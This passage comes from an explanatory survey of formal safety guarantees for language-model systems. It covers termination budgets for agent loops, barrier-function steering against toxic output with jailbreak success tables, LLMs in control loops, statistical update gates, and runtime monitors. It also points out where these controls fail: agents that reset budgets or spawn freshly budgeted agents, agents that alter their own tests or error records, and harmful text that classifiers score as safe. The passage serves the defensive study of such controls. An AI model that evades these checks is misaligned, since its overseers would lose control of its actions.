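which is never negative and falls by at least 1 each time the loop runs. As with neural Lyapunov functions, training uses only sampled runs, and a solver then checks the decrease for all values of the variables. The method proved termination for over 75% of a standard set of test problems. When the check fails, the program may still terminate.

Another of their examples is a loop that adds 1 to x while x³ < y, and the printed ranking function is max(y − x, 0). This function works if x starts at 0 or above. But if x = −10 and y = −500, the loop runs and the function stays at 0 after the step. Adding max(1 − x, 0) to it gives a function that decreases on every iteration when x and y are integers.

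A language model can also propose ranking functions. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a symbolic verifier checks the model's proposed function and the model uses the verifier's feedback to try again. The system proved termination for 333 programs (93% of the test set), 22 more than the winner of a 2026 termination competition.

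For an agent loop, the simplest ranking function is a budget kept by the surrounding program, like the six-round limit in the early-stopping study. The proof holds only if every step finishes, which requires a timeout on each model and tool call, and if the agent can't reset the budget or start work outside it. Suppose an agent with a budget of n can start two more agents, each with a budget of n − 1. The system must eventually stop, but a single agent with a budget of 20 can lead to 2²¹ − 1, or about 2 million, agents. If every new agent receives a fresh budget of 20, the system may never stop. One budget shared by all the agents avoids both problems, though no such budget limits what the agents do before they stop.

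### Keeping a classifier's score below a threshold

Several groups have used barrier functions, which prove that a system never enters a forbidden set, to stop language models from producing toxic text. Let h be a chosen threshold minus a classifier's toxicity score, so that h is positive when the score is acceptable. The controller must ensure that

ḣ ≥ −ah

for some constant a > 0. This lets h fall, but ever more slowly as it nears zero. It stays at or above h(0)e⁻ᵃᵗ, so the score never reaches the threshold.

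*Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to the model's output by intervening in the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word). *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes the method as an add-on filter that removes undesirable words.

Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, intervene inside the model instead. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which each layer updates in turn. The final list for the last token determines what the model writes next. Silvestre and colleagues add one token at the start of the prompt and let a controller steer its list as it passes through the layers, which they treat as continuous time. The controller can't set ḣ directly and can only change it over time, so it keeps h₁ = ḣ + ah at or above zero, which gives the required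 inequality.

They prove that for almost every choice of attention weights, some steering input always does this. The proof assumes that the classifier is smooth, that its gradient doesn't vanish at or just beyond the edge of the safe set, that the model starts in the safe set, and that the controller can apply inputs of any size. They don't design the controller or report experiments. The guarantee covers only one pass through the layers, so the model must start from a safe state again after each new token.

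Since this method lets h get arbitrarily close to zero, a small error could push the score over the threshold. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a margin ε by using the function

V(h) = ln(h/(h − ε)).

V grows without limit as h falls towards ε. With ε = 0.1, V is 0.41 at h = 0.3, 1.10 at h = 0.15 and 4.6 at h = 0.101. Whenever h is below a chosen level, the controller must make V fall towards its value at that level. V therefore stays finite, so h can't reach ε. The proof requires that h doesn't start out falling too fast, and it holds only while the model stays in a region where the controller can influence h₁. Singh and colleagues point out that "almost every choice of weights" applies to each state and layer separately, so someone has to check the condition over the whole region for each model.

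Singh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated model with two tokens, each a point on a circle. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the threshold increased from 0.08 with the earlier method to 0.34. The margin of 0.1 still failed in two runs, probably because the simulation updates the control at intervals while the proof assumes continuous updates. The typical control effort was 56 times larger. They make no claims about deployed models.

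Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, tested a related method, BarrierSteer, on real language models. They trained a network b to be positive on a model's internal states during safe responses and negative during unsafe ones. When b detects a violation, a formula finds the smallest correction that satisfies

∇b · u + αb ≥ 0,

where u is the change in the internal state since the previous token, and α sets the strength of the steering.

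The theorem's guarantee is weaker than the word "barrier" may suggest. In the main experiments α was 0.01, so if b is −1, the change only has to raise b by about 0.01. The theorem therefore guarantees only that a violation shrinks by about 1% per token. At that rate, it halves in about 69 tokens. Even this guarantee relies on a local approximation of how the internal state moves.

The measured results are better than the theorem requires. These are the shares of attacks that produced harmful responses:

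| Model | Nine standard attacks, before | After | Adaptive attack, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

Tran and colleagues used the same nine attack methods in training and testing, although the harmful requests in the test were new. They also tested an adaptive attack that was not used in training. It searches for prompts that beat the defended model, which is a form of optimisation against a score, and it succeeded much more often than the nine methods.

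With stronger steering (α = 0.3), the adaptive attack succeeded against Qwen only 1.3% of the time, but the model refused 70% of harmless test prompts, up from 28% without steering. Even at the weakest setting, its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 25% to 13%.

These guarantees all concern a learned classifier's output, not harm itself. If a polite, accurate recipe for a poison gets a low toxicity score, the model can produce it without violating the barrier condition. The margin ε helps only with errors that have a known bound. Singh and colleagues show that if a smooth substitute is always within η of the original classifier's score, a margin of ε for the substitute leaves at least ε − η for the original. Extending this argument to harm would require a bound on the gap between score and harm for every possible text. Tran and colleagues likewise condition their guarantee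 on the learned barrier capturing the intended safety property.

### A language model inside a control loop

Physical machines are a firmer basis for a proof because their state and dynamics are often known. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys designs in which a conventional controller acts within milliseconds, while a language model adjusts the controller's goals or limits every few seconds or minutes. The paper treats a slow reply from the language model as a delay, a failed call as a lost message, and a wrong answer as a disturbance.

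The fast loop then needs *input-to-state stability*. A system with state x and disturbance d has this property if, for every start and every time t,

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(largest ‖d(s)‖ for s from 0 to t).

β and γ are the same kinds of function as in output-to-state stability, so the effect of the starting state fades, and what remains depends on the size of the disturbance.

Suppose a language model chooses the temperature setting for a room, and each minute the heating system closes 20% of the gap between the actual temperature and the setting. Let x be the room's distance from the ideal temperature, and let d be the error in the model's setting. Then

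x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.2d(t).

Applying this repeatedly gives

|x(t)| ≤ 0.8ᵗ|x(0)| + largest |d|,

because 0.2 · (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 1. If the room starts 10 degrees from the ideal and the setting is never wrong by more than 2 degrees, the room is within about 2.1 degrees of the ideal after 20 minutes. If the model sometimes sets the temperature 60 degrees too high, the inequality still holds, but it allows the room to be 60 degrees too hot.

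The useful part of the guarantee is therefore the limit on d. Du and Chan assume a bound on the probability that the model's error exceeds a given size, and they call the resulting stability argument "a design template, not a theorem". Tests could estimate this probability for the situations they sample, but the inequality depends on the largest error over the whole period. If the system makes a call every ten minutes and each call's error has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the limit, there is a 76% chance that at least one does so in a day.

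A program that checks the model's output is a more reliable source of guarantees. If the ideal temperature lies between 18 and 24 degrees and the program rejects any setting outside that range, the error can't exceed 6 degrees, whatever the model writes. The proof doesn't show that the model will choose well within the range.

It also matters which quantity the model controls. Suppose the temperature setting is fixed at the ideal and the model sets k, the fraction of the gap x to close each minute. Then x(t+1) = (1 − k)x(t). With k = 0.2 the room converges, but with k = 2.5 each step multiplies x by −1.5, so the temperature swings further from the ideal each time. The effect of an error in k grows with the size of the gap, so the error can't be treated as a disturbance of fixed size. Limiting k to between 0.1 and 0.5 would keep this system stable, since each step would multiply x by at most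 0.9. In more complicated systems, switching between settings that are each stable can still cause instability.

Du and Chan say the main theoretical gap is the lack of Lyapunov-based stability proofs for systems with a language model in the loop. The template also requires an ideal setting to measure the error against. A heating system has one, but it's hard to define the ideal next email for an office assistant.

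### Updates that must pass a test

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The test freezes the proposed version, compares it with the current one on fresh data, and accepts the change only if the evidence is strong enough.

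Repeated testing would eventually let a bad update through if every test had the same chance of error. Wu and colleagues therefore divide a total error budget δ among the tests, for example by giving test k a share of

δ/(k(k + 1)).

With δ = 5%, the first three tests have error limits of 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the limits for the infinite sequence of tests add up to 5%. By the union bound, the probability of ever accepting an update that doesn't improve the true average score is at most 5%. The agent may use all earlier results to choose each proposal, as long as each test is valid for the proposal it examines.

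If U is the average score, with a maximum of 1, then with probability at least 95%, V = 1 − U never rises from one version of the agent to the next. But V may stay the same forever, since a gate that rejects everything also meets the guarantee. V also compares versions on one fixed measure, so it doesn't show that any version is stable while it runs.

The test can require a lot of data. For scores between 0 and 1, a simple version needs about 51,000 paired comparisons on the first attempt to have an 80% chance of accepting a true improvement of 0.02. It needs about 82,000 on the tenth attempt, when the error limit is much lower. A more efficient test might need fewer.

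Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a program that chooses settings for numerical integration, using 2,000 simulations of 40 rounds each. Accepting every change that looked better on eight sampled problems led to at least one bad acceptance in 76.5% of runs, while the gate made none. The final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the gate used 8.9 times as many comparisons. A fixed 5% limit on each test, without a shared budget, also made no errors and used slightly fewer comparisons, so this experiment doesn't show that the shared budget was necessary.

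They also ran the gate on an image classifier, where it accepted a retrained version that was 11.9 percentage points more accurate. It then rejected the next version, whose 0.4-point gain during development disappeared in 25,000 fresh comparisons.

The guarantee requires a *protected verification layer*. The agent must not be able to change the test, the test data or the record of how much error budget remains, and restarting the program must not reset that record. The gate can't detect harm that its score doesn't measure.

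### A limit on failed answers

A statistical gate can also check individual answers. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) considers a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of a model's released answers to fail an automatic check of dosages, citations and similar details. The model keeps learning while in use, so its failure rate may change. The method releases an answer only if the model's confidence passes a threshold, and it uses a statistical test based on betting to decide which of 15 thresholds are safe.

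One possible bet multiplies a threshold's wealth by 1.025 when an answer above the threshold passes the check and by 0.525 when one fails. If 5% of these answers fail, the expected factor is 1, so by Ville's inequality, large wealth is evidence that the failure rate is below 5%. To keep the total chance of error across all thresholds to 5%, a threshold's wealth must grow about 490-fold before the threshold is accepted. If the true failure rate is 1%, this typically takes about 340 such answers. The method releases no answers until it accepts a threshold.

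Under their theorem, with high probability and at every moment, the share of released answers that fail is at most 5% plus an allowance for drift and terms that shrink roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of answers released. The bound is much weaker early on. At N = 100, 1/√N is 10 percentage points, before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constant. The hospital could therefore exceed its 5% limit in the early weeks without contradicting the theorem.

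The proof also assumes that failure rates rise as the confidence threshold is relaxed, that updates take effect only between answers, and that drift is limited. Khosravi and Huo state that the guarantee is relative to the automatic check. A harmful answer that passes the check therefore counts as a success. If the check is fast enough to run before release, the operator could block every answer that fails. The statistical method is more useful when the result arrives after release.

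### Monitoring and repairing a certificate

When the dynamics are unknown, a program can still check a barrier or Lyapunov function at the states a system visits. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) does this for a simulated delivery drone that must avoid 1,024 other drones. The monitor is given the set of unsafe states but no formula for the dynamics. It estimates a barrier function's rate of change from its values at successive observations, 0.1 seconds apart.

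The monitor can warn of problems that watching for collisions would miss, because a barrier condition may fail before the drone hits anything. The advantage is greater for stability, because no finite run can prove that a system will never converge, but a single rise in V shows that V is not a valid Lyapunov function. A second monitor estimates how soon the drone could violate safety or the barrier conditions, given a limit on its acceleration.

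Yu and colleagues add the states that trigger warnings to the training data, then retrain the controller and the barrier function. The averages over 50 new runs were:

| Version | Time spent in safe states | Time the barrier's rate condition held |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.99% | 45.38% |
| Retrained on observed collisions only | 96.61% | Not reported |
| Retrained on property and barrier violations | 99.13% | 90.66% |

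The repaired drone was much safer, but its barrier function still failed the rate condition about 9% of the time, so the function wasn't a certificate. Yu and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee that repaired controllers are correct, and that a repair could in principle make a controller worse.

A monitor can enforce safety by handing control to a backup that is known to be safe, a method called *shielding*. It must do so while the backup can still work. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 · 5) = 40 metres to stop, so a monitor that reacts 30 metres from a wall is too late. For many software agents, the obvious backup is to stop, but stopping halfway through a bank transfer or a database change can cause damage unless the software can undo the unfinished work.

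### Choosing what to certify

The methods that do enforce a property have the same basic structure:

| Guarantee | State in the proof | What enforces it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop ends | A budget | The program that runs the loop | Everything the agent does before it stops |
| The toxicity score stays below a threshold | The token lists in a continuous-time model | A controller that steers the first token | Harm that the classifier misses |
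| A machine stays near its target | The machine's physical state | A fast controller and limits on the model's output | Bad choices within the limits |
| Bad updates are unlikely | The current version's average score | A gate with an error budget | Anything the score doesn't measure |
| Few released answers fail a check | The betting record for each threshold | A rule for releasing answers | Harm that the check misses |

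An engineer can apply this structure by starting with the harm to prevent and looking for a component that can block it. Suppose an agent must never delete customer records. A classifier that checks the agent's messages for deletions would have to interpret language correctly every time. A database can instead refuse every delete command from the agent's account. The state is then a table of permissions, and engineers can verify the code that enforces it. The verified property still has to rule out the harm, because an agent with permission to edit records could blank every field without deleting any.
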